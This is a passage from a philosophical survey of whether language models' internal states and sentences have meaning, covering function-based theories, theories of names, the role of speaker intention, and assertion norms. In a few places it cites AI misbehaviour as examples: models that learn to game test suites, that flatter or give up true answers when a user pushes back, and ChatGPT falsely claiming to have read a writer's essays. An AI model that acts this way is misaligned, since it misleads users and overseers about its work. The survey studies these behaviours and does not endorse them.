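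One difficulty is that training produced these components without anyone designing them, and engineers mostly don't know what they do. Williams reports that Hurshman (2024) concludes that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how they work. Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Williams holds that the minerals had the function of forming those structures because that is how they helped the concrete survive. In the same way, people can give a network's components functions by wanting something from the network as a whole.

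According to Williams, a theory of function for AI systems should meet three requirements:

- *Normativity*: there must be something that a component is supposed to do, so that it can malfunction.
- *Misrepresentation*: a component whose function is to carry information about something must be able to fail, and so be wrong about it.
- *Explanatory relevance*: the functions must suit the purposes for which researchers attribute content to a model's states.

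He uses the first against a weaker notion from a 1975 paper by Robert Cummins. A part's *Cummins function* is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system that we want to explain. If a chatbot regularly gives wrong answers about Missouri's ballot, the internal states that produce those answers have a Cummins function, as do the states that produce right answers, and neither kind is malfunctioning. On Williams's account, a state that produces wrong answers has failed, because the people who deploy the chatbot want right ones.

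Selected-effect functions also meet the first two requirements, so Williams's case depends on the third. He points out that researchers who study the inside of models mostly want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and make models more useful. They care about how a component contributes to present uses, which may differ from the role training gave it.

The account also avoids the problem that preference tuning rewards whatever the judges believe. People who consult a voter guide want to know who is on the ballot, so an answer that matches a mistaken website fails them even if training rewarded it. The two theories therefore have different implications for several of the cases so far, even if the original training selected for states that track the facts.

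| Case | Do its states have content about the world? Selected effects | Deployment functions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a trained model, used for factual questions | Yes, by inheritance | Yes |
| Swamp LLM, used for factual questions | Not until feedback has selected its states | Yes, from its first use |
| Swamp LLM that nobody uses | No | No |
| Trained model in a new use, weights unchanged | Yes, the old content | Yes, but the new use can change it |

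On Williams's account, use alone isn't enough for representation. Tea leaves have had the deployment function of predicting the future because people have used them to predict it, but no part of the arrangement contributes by carrying information about the future. So tea leaves don't misrepresent the future, although the people who read them may.

One difficulty is that if a component has a function only when it contributes, it loses that function as soon as it breaks and so can't malfunction. Williams speaks of a component's "characteristic contribution", which suggests that what it usually does determines what it is supposed to do. But then the account needs a record of usual performance, and a state that has always been wrong about Missouri's ballot would have no record of being right about it. One could reply that the state belongs to a more general mechanism, which is usually right about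 other ballots.

Explanatory relevance also probably does not always favour present use. Suppose a model has learned to detect which inputs a test suite covers, and its later layers use a state that carries this information. Nobody deploys the model to game tests, so the state does not contribute to its deployment function, and the account gives it no content about tests. Yet researchers trying to predict failures hope to find states of this kind, and the state exists because of what training rewarded. A state that tracks what a chatbot's user would like to hear raises the same problem, unless someone deployed the chatbot to flatter people. Researchers may therefore need to know both what a component is for now and what training selected it for.

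### The coin machine

The most serious objection to the account is that if the standard for a model's states depends on what people want from the model, the content of those states may be extrinsic, supplied by the people who interpret them. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) finds reason to look for content in AI systems in the way producers present them as saying things and making suggestions, and in the way people treat them as sources of information. A sceptic can agree that people do this and reply that it shows only that the meaning comes from those people.

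In a 1987 essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a state called Q. If a worthless metal disc of the right size sets off Q, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose someone then ships the machine to Panama, where its new owner wants it to accept a local coin, the quarter-balboa, which sets off Q just as well. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but Q is now right when it responds to a quarter-balboa and wrong when it responds to an American quarter.

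Dennett rejected the common view that human thoughts have meaning of their own and Q does not. Suppose you want to be alive in the 25th century, and you build a robot to protect the capsule in which you hibernate. The robot has to fend for itself and form plans you never foresaw, but its purposes still derive from yours. Dennett argued that natural selection built human beings in a similar way, as machines for preserving genes, so if derived content is second-rate, ours is too. He also applied the point to frogs. If zookeepers move a threatened species to an enclosure without flies and feed it by throwing pellets, the signal in a frog's eye will start to serve a new purpose, and at first there may be no fact as to whether it means "fly" or "pellet".

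John Searle held that minds have intrinsic content, while computers have only the content we give them. He also thought that functions, even biological ones, depend on what observers value. If we valued thumping noises above everything else, he wrote, the function of the heart would be to make them. On his view, neither training nor deployment could give a model content of its own. Dretske, by contrast, thought that some natural functions, such as those of sense organs, don't depend on anyone's values, though a fuel gauge gets its function from us. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) quotes his thesis that all facts about representation "are facts about informational functions", which such theories treat as part of the natural world.

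Papineau's reason for separating original from derived content doesn't depend on Searle's view of functions. If states got their content only from being interpreted by other states with content, the explanation would never end. It ends with natural selection because selection designs things without having thoughts. The owner of the drinks machine, by contrast, has intentions that are already about coins. This seems to be a real difference between the machine and the frog, and Dennett's comparison with genes doesn't remove it, since genes don't literally want anything. But it is a difference in where a standard comes from, so it doesn't show that the machine lacks one, and a state needs only a correctness condition to misrepresent.

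A trained language model falls between the two. The algorithm that adjusts the weights has no thoughts, but the people who choose the reward do, so selected-effect functions in a model also depend partly on human purposes. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that a developer who chooses a reward isn't *interpreting* the model's states, and that the content of those states is therefore intrinsic. Williams can say something similar, because users may not know that a component exists, and what it represents depends partly on what it responds to. The owner of the drinks machine can't make Q mean that it is raining, because Q carries no information about rain, whereas someone can read a message about rain into the tracks of ants even if the tracks carry no such information.

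On Williams's account, but not on a historical one, people can sometimes change a state's content after training just by wanting something different from the model, as with the school in England. This makes deployment functions more like interpretation than selected-effect functions are. Deployment functions can give a sceptic a good reason to call a false answer the model's error by the standards of its job, but they don't show that the standard belongs to the model independently of the people who gave it the job.

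### Goals that a model has now

Other theories base the standard on the system's present organisation, without appealing to its past or to anyone's plans for it. Papineau discusses accounts by Christopher Boorse and by John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, on which a trait's function is what it contributes now, or tends to contribute, to an organism's goals or survival. On such accounts, Swampman's heart would have the function of pumping blood because it helps to keep him alive, and his visual states would have functions too. Papineau doesn't think this refutes the historical view. He argues that in practice, anyone who wants to understand a complex system, such as a watch, has to ask what designed its parts to work together. That is good advice about how to study a watch, but it doesn't show that an identical object without a designer couldn't tell the time.

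On these accounts, swamp LLMs would have the same content as their trained duplicates, provided that language models have goals to which their states can contribute. Survival is a poor candidate for such a goal, because an animal dies if it stops eating, but a model's weights file stays intact whether or not anyone runs it. A model that answers well is more likely to remain in service, so its states do contribute to its future in a way. But it remains in service because people are satisfied, and flattery can satisfy them as well as accuracy can.

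A goal might instead be an outcome that a system keeps working towards when something interferes. The blog post *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* argues that mechanisms which compensate for disturbances can define what counts as an error in an artefact, even if no designer intended it. For example, if a telescope mount keeps turning back to the same star after gusts of wind, losing the star is a failure. A model working as a coding agent can behave like this when it runs a program, reads the error message, changes the code and tries again until the tests pass. If a state in the model marks a function in the code as the source of the error, and the error lies elsewhere, the state has led the model away from its goal.

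The goal is hard to identify. An agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass may be aiming for a correct program, a passing score or a satisfied user. Experiments such as Højmark and colleagues' test for reward-seeking can help distinguish these goals.

One could also look inside the model for something that represents its goal. In the abstract of another paper, listed on PhilPeople, Williams compares states of language models with human intentions on five properties and finds that some resemble intentions in many respects but differ in important ways. A theory of content can't be based on this evidence, however, because a state that represents a goal already has content. Treating a goal as only persistent, self-correcting behaviour avoids this circularity.

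Cojocariu would say that such a goal falls far short of grounding, because he takes grounding to be something organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them. Nothing in the coding example suggests that the outcome matters to the model. But if the question is only whether the model's states can be wrong, persistence may be enough, as it is for the telescope. A model would then meet this condition in some uses and not others. The same weights might serve a goal for an hour while an agent repairs a program, and serve none when they supply the next word of a document.

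## Meaning inherited from a language community

In the theories discussed so far, a model's internal states get their correctness conditions from training, use or goals, and its sentences matter mainly as products of those states. But anyone who knows English knows what would make "Missouri has a Senate race this year" true. According to the fifth premise of the main argument, outputs are about the world because the states behind them are. On the rival view, outputs get their truth conditions from the public language they belong to, whatever those states represent, if anything.

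### An accurate state and a false sentence

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia. One of its internal states marks Canberra as the capital, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 95% and "Sydney" 5%. If the software picks at random according to these probabilities, about one answer in twenty will be "The capital of Australia is Sydney." That sentence is false even though the internal state is accurate, if it is about Australia at all. A model whose state marked Sydney as the capital could likewise output a true sentence by luck.

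People produce such mismatches too. Stone and Stojnić's *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes a speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats". The speaker's belief is true, but the sentence is false and would lose the point in a trivia contest. The sentence would be true if it took its truth condition from the belief that led to it.

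So a sentence can have a different truth condition from the state that produced it. But marks need more than the shape of an English sentence to have a truth condition, because ants can leave tracks in that shape by accident. How the marks were produced must also matter, and the accounts below differ on which aspect of that history is relevant.

### Names and their histories

On an older theory of names, "Peano" refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about Peano. Saul Kripke argued instead that a name refers to whatever it was first given to, and that later speakers pick it up from one another in a chain that leads back to that naming.

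Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a student, Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts the news to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it. The one substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true only of Gödel, but his message is still about Peano, so it is false.

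A model trained on the same sentence receives a word with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen use this against the argument that a text-only model has only form to work with. People have already used the words in its training text to refer to things, and this history can fix what the words refer to even if the next user knows nothing about it. Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model does too, so they don't claim to have shown that models' words refer, but they count a model's fairly normal conversation as evidence that it belongs.

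They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. They expect most people to accept that he can refer to Peano. That is plausible, but people probably also credit Izzy with thoughts and intentions because he is human, so the example doesn't show that the history of the words is enough for reference.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), draws the stronger conclusion that models can use names, and words for kinds of things, with their usual reference. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2025), objects that training treats online posts only as data on which words follow which, not as sentences about anything. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books can likewise ignore what the philosophers meant. The comparison seems unfair, because the number of "and"s hardly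 depends on what a book is about, whereas the words around "Peano" depend heavily on who Peano was. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's account of how it works, which is weak evidence because, by that same account, the chatbot was repeating published descriptions and could not observe its internal states.

Wheeler still thinks that a model's sentences can be true or false, because its designers set out to build something that outputs true answers and succeeded. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, though it has no intentions. This is close to Williams's idea of deployment functions, applied to sentences instead of components. Wheeler's account works for a thermostat because someone decided which words would go with which readings, but Stone and Stojnić point out that nobody did this for chatbots. When ChatGPT writes "those pieces" in reply to a user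 who has mentioned some essays, no designer chose that phrase to refer to the essays. A general intention that the outputs be true doesn't determine what they mean, and a sentence must already mean something before it can be true.

### Consumers of names and copies of words

Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning could give a language model's states content, but he thinks the model's sentences can still be meaningful. He bases his argument on two theories of language.

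In Gareth Evans's 1982 account of names, each name has a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community associates with the bearer of the name. *Producers* can meet the bearer, recognise it and add what they learn to the practice. *Consumers* only use what others have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Some of the information may be false, but it is still about Aristotle, because he is the person the producers dealt with.

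Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of names. They have stored much of the information that people associate with names, which they show by answering questions and rephrasing or expanding their answers. Researchers have also had promising results getting earlier models, such as BERT and GPT-2, to sort names into people, places and organisations without extensive special training. Consumers use a name in the full sense, so on this view the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle when a model uses it.

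The account keeps part of the sceptics' view, because a text-only model is a consumer of every name it uses, while people are producers for at least some. Harnad would call this difference decisive, since people learn new words through words they have already grounded for themselves. It seems not to matter on Grindrod's version of Evans's view, because whether someone is a producer or a consumer is a separate matter for each name. Evans himself also required speakers to show that they intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which of several bearers a name has on a given occasion. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that the rest of the conversation could settle which bearer is meant.

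His second theory, Millikan's, needs no such change. Millikan explains words roughly as she explains hearts, by what earlier copies did. People keep using a word because both speakers and hearers benefit when hearers respond to it in the usual way. Statements, for example, survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. A particular statement still has the function of giving true beliefs when it misleads someone. Its truth condition comes from a rule that maps sentences to situations, as with the bees' dances.

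On Grindrod's reading of Millikan, a new use of a word belongs to this lineage if the word's function helps explain why that use was produced. The ant's line doesn't meet this condition because it matches a sentence only by coincidence. The ant could have left the same line even if nobody had ever found English useful. A language model is different because it picked up in training many of the factors that lead people to use a word, and these factors affect when the model uses it.

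Grindrod contrasts this with a program that predicts each word only from the one before. After "of", such a program makes the same predictions whatever the rest of the text is about. He thinks the program analyzes text too shallowly to capture why people use the words they do, so a word's function doesn't help explain why the program outputs it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, are more willing to count the output of simple predictors as meaningful. A program that predicts each word from the previous thousand mostly copies passages from its source text, and the copies mean what the originals did. Even a program that draws single words without regard to context copies each of them from somewhere, so the words are meaningful, although the strings are nearly always gibberish. This more inclusive view seems better, because people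 wrote "of Spain" when those words were useful, and that is part of the reason a two-word predictor outputs them. Large models are plainly much more sensitive than this predictor to whether a whole string makes sense.

### Referential profiles

A history that links "Paris" to a city in France doesn't explain how a model can write about that city in one conversation and about Paris, Texas, in another. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) tries to explain this. Rhee thinks that talk of words "hooking onto" things encourages us to picture reference as a single line between a word and an object. In practice, we judge that someone is referring to Paris from a range of abilities, such as telling Paris from other places, drawing conclusions about it, accepting corrections and keeping to the subject. Rhee calls such an organised set of abilities and associations a *referential profile*.

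People build these profiles partly from perception and memory. A text-only model can have at most a derivative version, built from the traces that human profiles leave in text. These traces recur in many contexts, so training turns them into stable patterns spread across the model's weights and activations, and the context determines which pattern becomes active. To continue "The Louvre is located in", a model has to activate a different profile of "Paris" from the one it needs for a sentence about Texas.

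Profiles help to explain how a model keeps several bearers of a name apart, but they can't replace the history of the name. Luke's sparse profile of Peano fits Gödel better than it fits Peano. Rhee accepts this and offers profiles as an addition to causal chains. The proposal is weaker where Rhee says that a profile determines which claims about a thing are correct. If everyone associated Sydney with "capital of Australia", the shared profile would include a mistake, because which city is the capital depends on how Australia is governed, not on people's profiles.

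### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that any of these histories is enough. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced it had certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.

It follows that a model's outputs have no literal meaning.

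Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call Sita's statement false. If so, what she said depends on which kind of bat she had in mind, even though nobody could have guessed it.

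Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous in this way. "Malik is quite tall" may be true if the speaker is comparing Malik with other five-year-olds and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. Any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. They conclude that a speaker's intentions and beliefs must always settle which conventions are in force.

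These intentions can be unconscious and implicit. Someone who understands both meanings of "bat" has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If the animal concept leads the person to say "bat", that connection is an implicit intention to talk about the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can borrow reference from others. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, she can pass the report on without knowing which kind of bat it is, and her words will mean whatever the first speaker meant. But they think such cases are rare, and that borrowing requires an intention. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Although a causal chain links the emperor to this person's use of the name, the person is talking about the aardvark.

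They make a similar objection to the proposal in *Making AI Intelligible* that a system can denote the main causal source of a set of information it received in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer was the main source of what a model stored under that name, the model would refer to the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score. This is a difficulty if a model has only one store of information per name, but less of one if it forms different profiles for different bearers, as Rhee suggests.

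### Whether models lack the intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise by appealing to how models process text. Tokens often don't match the smallest units that have meaning. The token "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or baseball. The same kind of network could process protein sequences or a fish's brain activity, and nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for words. Since training rewards only the prediction of tokens, any implicit intention a model has would be an intention to predict tokens.

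The point about "bat" is true only of the vector the model starts with. Stone and Stojnić cite studies from 2019 and 2021 which found that vectors in later layers distinguish between senses of a word. The point about fish would apply equally to brains, because neurons don't carry labels either, and similar neurons serve vision, hearing and speech. The last point is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

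These replies don't show that models have the intentions. But on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and the words it leads to. Suppose a model has one state for the animal and another for the equipment, and the first leads it to write "bat". The model then lacks the implicit intention only if the first state doesn't represent the animal. So the second premise depends on whether a model's states have content. The first four premises of the main argument were meant to establish that they do, so someone who accepts that argument has a reason to doubt this one.

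### Why the outputs would still seem meaningful

People learn a lot from the outputs, which may seem puzzling if the outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers give them an *ersatz meaning* by, in effect, pretending that a competent English speaker produced them. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Nothing settles what "bat" means in this reply. Readers assume it means the animal, because the reply would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false, and they learn something true. The philosopher Fintan Mallory similarly holds that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a kind of make-believe, and he also uses this view to explain how chatbots can give people knowledge.

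Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful although the copier has no intentions, because the copier preserves a text whose author had intentions. They deny that language models preserve meaning in a comparable way. If there were a language, English*, whose texts looked exactly like English texts but had quite different meanings, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. Such a model therefore seems to be sensitive to the statistics of text and not to whether anyone could understand the text.

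But a photocopier would also produce the same marks from an English* book, and the copy would mean what the book means. If models inherit meaning from their training text, their outputs would likewise be sentences of English*, as the test allows. The better objection is that a chatbot's sentences, unlike a photocopy's, are mostly new and so can't inherit an author's message. They can still inherit the meanings of their words and grammatical forms, which give a sentence such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" its truth condition.

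### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić accept, at least for the sake of argument, that chatbots lack communicative intentions, but they reject the first premise for people as well as chatbots. According to standard models of speech, a speaker's brain first selects an entry from a mental dictionary and then works out how to pronounce it. The selection is automatic and sometimes goes wrong, as it did with "rats". Stone and Stojnić hold that the selected entry determines which word the speaker has used, and that the word's history determines its meaning.

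This also explains Sita's mistake. Her brain selected the word for the animal, so her sentence was about an animal and was false. Her selection and her intention agree, so we can't tell from her case which of them settled the meaning. In the "rats" case they disagree, and the meaning matches the selection. A model's internal states can also select one word "bat" rather than the other, through the contextual vectors that distinguish the two.

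Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the person who said "rats" at least intended to speak English, and that this intention made the conventions of English apply. This reply saves a weaker form of their premise, that a speaker needs a general intention but not one for each word. It is doubtful that even a general intention is always necessary. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves because it was built to act in accordance with the rules, although it doesn't intend to follow them. Grindrod adds the philosopher Emma Borg's point that people may have needed intentions to establish the conventions of a language, but not every time they used it afterward.

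Pronouns are harder because their reference changes from one use to the next. Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules settle their reference too. They give the example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find the sentence odd and take "her" to be a mistake for "him", although it would make sense if "her" referred to Thatcher. If the speaker's intention determined the reference, people should easily hear the sentence that way. A rule seems to link the pronoun to the name in the same grammatical position, and no intention can override it.

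Grindrod is more cautious about words such as "that". Theories that explain what these words refer to without appealing to the speaker's intentions often appeal to gestures, intonation or what stands out in the surroundings, and a text-only model has little or no access to these. Some outputs may therefore have no definite meaning. If a chatbot writes "There is something in the boot" and nothing in the conversation suggests a car or footwear, there may be no fact about which kind of boot the sentence is about. But this isn't a reason to call a sentence such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" meaningless.

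### What a false sentence leaves open

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. As Stone and Stojnić recount, it told her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Anyone who knows English and what happened can tell that these statements were false, without knowing whether the model had any state that represented her essays or was asserting anything.

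Stone and Stojnić's account applies even to systems that nobody would credit with internal states that represent the world. They describe a program that finds passages relevant to a question and combines them using simple paraphrase rules. If a passage contains the claim that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, the program may repeat it. Its sentence will then be false of Peano, even though nothing in the program has the function of keeping track of him. A false sentence is therefore not evidence that something inside the system misrepresents the world.

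The history of words could still help determine what a model's states are about. Luke's *belief*, like his text message, is about Peano and not Gödel because of the sentence he read. If a model has a state that plays a similar role, the same history could make that state about Peano. But Luke's belief already represented someone, and the history only determined whom. A causal chain from Peano through the training text to a pattern of activation doesn't by itself make that pattern a representation of Peano, even when the pattern leads to a sentence that is a false statement about him.

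## Being answerable to a norm

A program that only paraphrases its sources can output the false sentence "Peano proved arithmetic incomplete", but few people would say the program had made a mistake. A mistake seems to require someone who was supposed to get things right. Some philosophers think content requires this too, and that nothing is true or false unless someone is answerable for it. If they are right, training or use could give a model's states correctness conditions only if it also made the model answerable in this way.

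### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". The user links to an Australian government page that names Canberra. The chatbot then apologises, says that the capital is Canberra, and adds that people often confuse the two because Sydney is larger. Its first answer might have been wrong in any of three senses:

- *An observer grades it as wrong.* The observer compares the answer with some standard and finds that it falls short. One can do this to anything, including the tracks of ants.
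- *It fails a function.* The answer, or a state behind it, doesn't do what it is supposed to do, like a thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a room at 15.
- *It violates a norm that binds its producer.* Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, gives the example of telling someone that the bank is open on Sundays. The speaker owes it to that person, and not to people in general, that this is true and that there was a good reason to say it.

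A faulty thermometer fails to perform its function, but it isn't accountable for the failure. A doctor who guesses a diagnosis violates a norm even if the guess is correct.

A sceptic about language models thinks their outputs are wrong only in the first sense. If a model's sentences inherit their meaning from English, as Stone and Stojnić hold, being wrong in the first sense is enough to make them false, because English supplies the standard the observer applies. Theories based on selected effects or deployment functions need the second sense, since they derive correctness conditions from what a state is supposed to do. The third sense matters to Saul Kripke's Wittgenstein, Robert Brandom and John Haugeland, who doubt that a function, or a tendency to behave in a certain way, is enough.

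### Rules, scores and commitment

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

All the person's earlier answers fit both rules, so they can't be what makes 125 right and 5 wrong. A disposition to answer 125 can't be either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If dispositions determined what people meant, those mistakes would be correct by their own rules. Dispositions determine what someone will answer, which may differ from what they ought to answer given what they mean. Kripke makes the same point about machines. Whether an adding machine with a slipping gear has malfunctioned depends on the program its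 designer intended, not on the machine alone.

According to Kripke's Wittgenstein, no fact about a person alone settles whether that person means addition. Other people count someone as meaning addition if the person's answers agree with theirs often enough, and they treat the remaining differences as mistakes. On this view, a chatbot that always called Sydney the capital of Australia would be wrong because other speakers correct it, not because of its own dispositions. Chatbots nearly always use the word "capital" as other speakers do, so they seem to pass the test of agreement, but it is less clear that they belong to the community that applies the test.

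Millikan replied to Kripke in 1990 that a mechanism's function depends on what explained its past successes, not on its dispositions. In Kripke's example, the clause about numbers above 57 never helped anyone get a sum right. This answers the sceptic about quus, but the same reasoning can favour a mistaken rule. If a model learned to identify leap years from tests that included no century years, the exception for 2100 never helped it get an answer right. If it then calls 2100 a leap year, its history gives us no reason to count that as a mistake, although a community that knows the calendar has one.

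Brandom explains meaning through commitments. To assert something is to undertake a commitment to defend it if someone challenges it with good reason, and to entitle others to rely on it. Speakers keep score of each other's commitments and entitlements. The user in the example might keep score like this:

1. The chatbot says that the capital is Sydney. The user counts it as committed to this and to whatever follows, such as that the capital is on the coast.
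2. Without a reason for doubt, the user also treats it as entitled to the claim, and tells a friend that Australia's capital is on the coast.
3. The government page removes the entitlement. The chatbot now has to defend the claim or withdraw it.
4. It withdraws the claim. The user deletes both commitments from the score, adds one to Canberra, and has to correct what the friend heard.

Brandom holds that each scorekeeper distinguishes what people take to be true from what is true, and can do so even for a belief that everyone shares. The score therefore doesn't make truth a matter of majority opinion.

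Haugeland, who complained that computers "don't give a damn", holds that a thinker must care whether its claims are true of the object. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, describe his example of birds that eat butterflies. Most of the poisonous butterflies are yellow, and the birds have a detector for yellow that stops them from attacking. A pattern of red and green stripes also sets it off, although butterflies with that pattern are usually edible. Haugeland denies that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow. Since every normal bird reacts this way, the most we can say is that the detector has a design limitation. People can be wrong about colours because they hold objects to standards of consistency. A glance, a colorimeter and a chemical test should all give the same colour for a butterfly, and if they don't, something has gone wrong and needs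 explaining.

The example is evidence against theories on which a state means whatever normally causes it. It is weaker evidence against Millikan's and Papineau's theories, on which the signal's meaning depends on how the birds use it. On those theories, the signal probably means that the butterfly is poisonous, so it is false of most striped butterflies even if every bird makes the same error.

By Haugeland's standard, the chatbot should treat the conflict between its answer and the government page as a sign that one of them is wrong, look for further evidence, and refuse to accept both, rather than just replace one city with another. A chatbot with a search tool can do some of this. Mann and Pain add that Haugeland doesn't rule out that commitment is itself a function, perhaps one that arises through learning or cultural evolution. But even a chatbot that checked everything might not care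 about the answer in Haugeland's sense.

### What the retraction shows

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, discusses a retraction almost identical to this one and explains it by training. Judges preferred replies that admitted errors, so tuning made such replies more probable. Once the user's correction is part of the conversation, the model gives a higher probability to an apology and to "Canberra". In a new conversation, it may say "Sydney" again. Leighton calls this capacity to adjust to norms *norm-sensitivity*. He thinks chatbots have it but lack *norm-responsibility*, the capacity to recognise that the norms apply to oneself and to own one's commitments.

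Training produced the apology, but that doesn't rule out a commitment behind it, since children also learn to apologise because adults approve. A more informative test is whether the chatbot would also withdraw a *true* answer when the user merely insisted. If it would, its retractions depend on the user's displeasure and not on the evidence. The studies of flattery suggest that tuned models sometimes behave this way, so a single apology is very weak evidence of commitment.

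Forgetting is also weak evidence that a model can't be answerable for what it says, since a person who can't form new memories can still make a claim and withdraw it within a conversation. Leighton replies that even a model with long-term memory only *retrieves* its earlier statements. To own them, it would have to identify them as its own, treat them as constraints on what it says later, and take responsibility for reconciling any conflicts. A system with memory could do at least part of this, and whether it does is an empirical question. Leighton's position is unstable because he says both that better training won't close the gap, since the distinction is conceptual, and that his analysis concerns only current architectures. We can't determine which side of a conceptual distinction a particular system falls on from the distinction alone.

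A stronger claim is that only the user keeps score. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Wittgenstein and Brandom to argue that conversations with language models have three features, however capable the model is:

- People alone enforce the standard of correctness.
- People alone are accountable for what happens when someone acts on an output.
- An output has no standing at all unless people take it up. (Even an answer that someone reads and rejects has some standing, as a move that failed.)

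On this view, the answer "Sydney" was wrong but wasn't the model's mistake, because the model never made a commitment that could fail. Making a commitment requires a position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction each other, and no behaviour, on a benchmark or elsewhere, could prove that a model has one. For Fenoglio, a chatbot that notices a contradiction between two of the user's messages is only producing text that people then assess, even if it seems to be keeping score of the user's commitments.

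If no behaviour could be evidence of commitment, the retraction isn't evidence against it either. The question is then whether people have given chatbots such a position, and to some extent they have. Users challenge chatbots, expect reasons from them, and stop relying on those that are often wrong. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the full position.

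Plausibly, only people enforce correctness, but that doesn't show that only people determine what is correct. If every user believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, nobody would correct a chatbot that said so, but its answer would still be false.

### Whether chatbots assert anything

Butlin once argued that predicting words can't give a model functions that concern the world. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) now combine functions with norms, holding that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and if the people it deals with can sanction it. Models with only pre-training fail the first requirement, while models tuned for correctness may meet it but fail the second.

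Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that sanctions on this account require people to keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and preference tuning makes some chatbots sensitive to people's assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot, because for that to be so it would probably have to be conscious or care about something. They compare the chatbot to a thermometer with a feedback button. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but it still doesn't assert that the room is at 20 degrees.

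Williams and Bayne draw a less negative conclusion. Chatbots defend their claims, explain them, mostly avoid contradicting them and withdraw them under challenge, as people do when they make assertions. Some evidence also suggests that chatbots have internal states that resemble beliefs. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found directions in the activations of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activations along these directions, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa.

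Williams and Bayne compare chatbots with toddlers. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day probably doesn't meet every condition for assertion, but is on the way to asserting things. Williams and Bayne think toddlers like this and chatbots are both *proto-asserters*, which have only some of the features of an asserter or have them only in part. On this view, the chatbot that retracts its claim partly meets the norms for withdrawing one, even if it has nothing to lose.

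This seems a better description than a plain yes or no, but it needs a limit, because the thermometer also meets two of the three conditions for sanctions. Chatbots presumably differ from the thermometer in that they can give reasons and draw consequences. Williams and Bayne reject Mallory's view that conversation with a chatbot is make-believe because, they argue, that view leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator.

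### Who owes the apology

If the chatbot can't owe anyone the truth, perhaps a person or company owes it instead. In 2013 the philosopher Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to what an eight-year-old girl says when her father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for them. Green and Michel likewise treat a system that issues traffic fines for a police department as speaking on the department's behalf. Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary chatbot does not speak for anyone in this way, because nobody chose or endorsed the particular sentence "The capital is Sydney".

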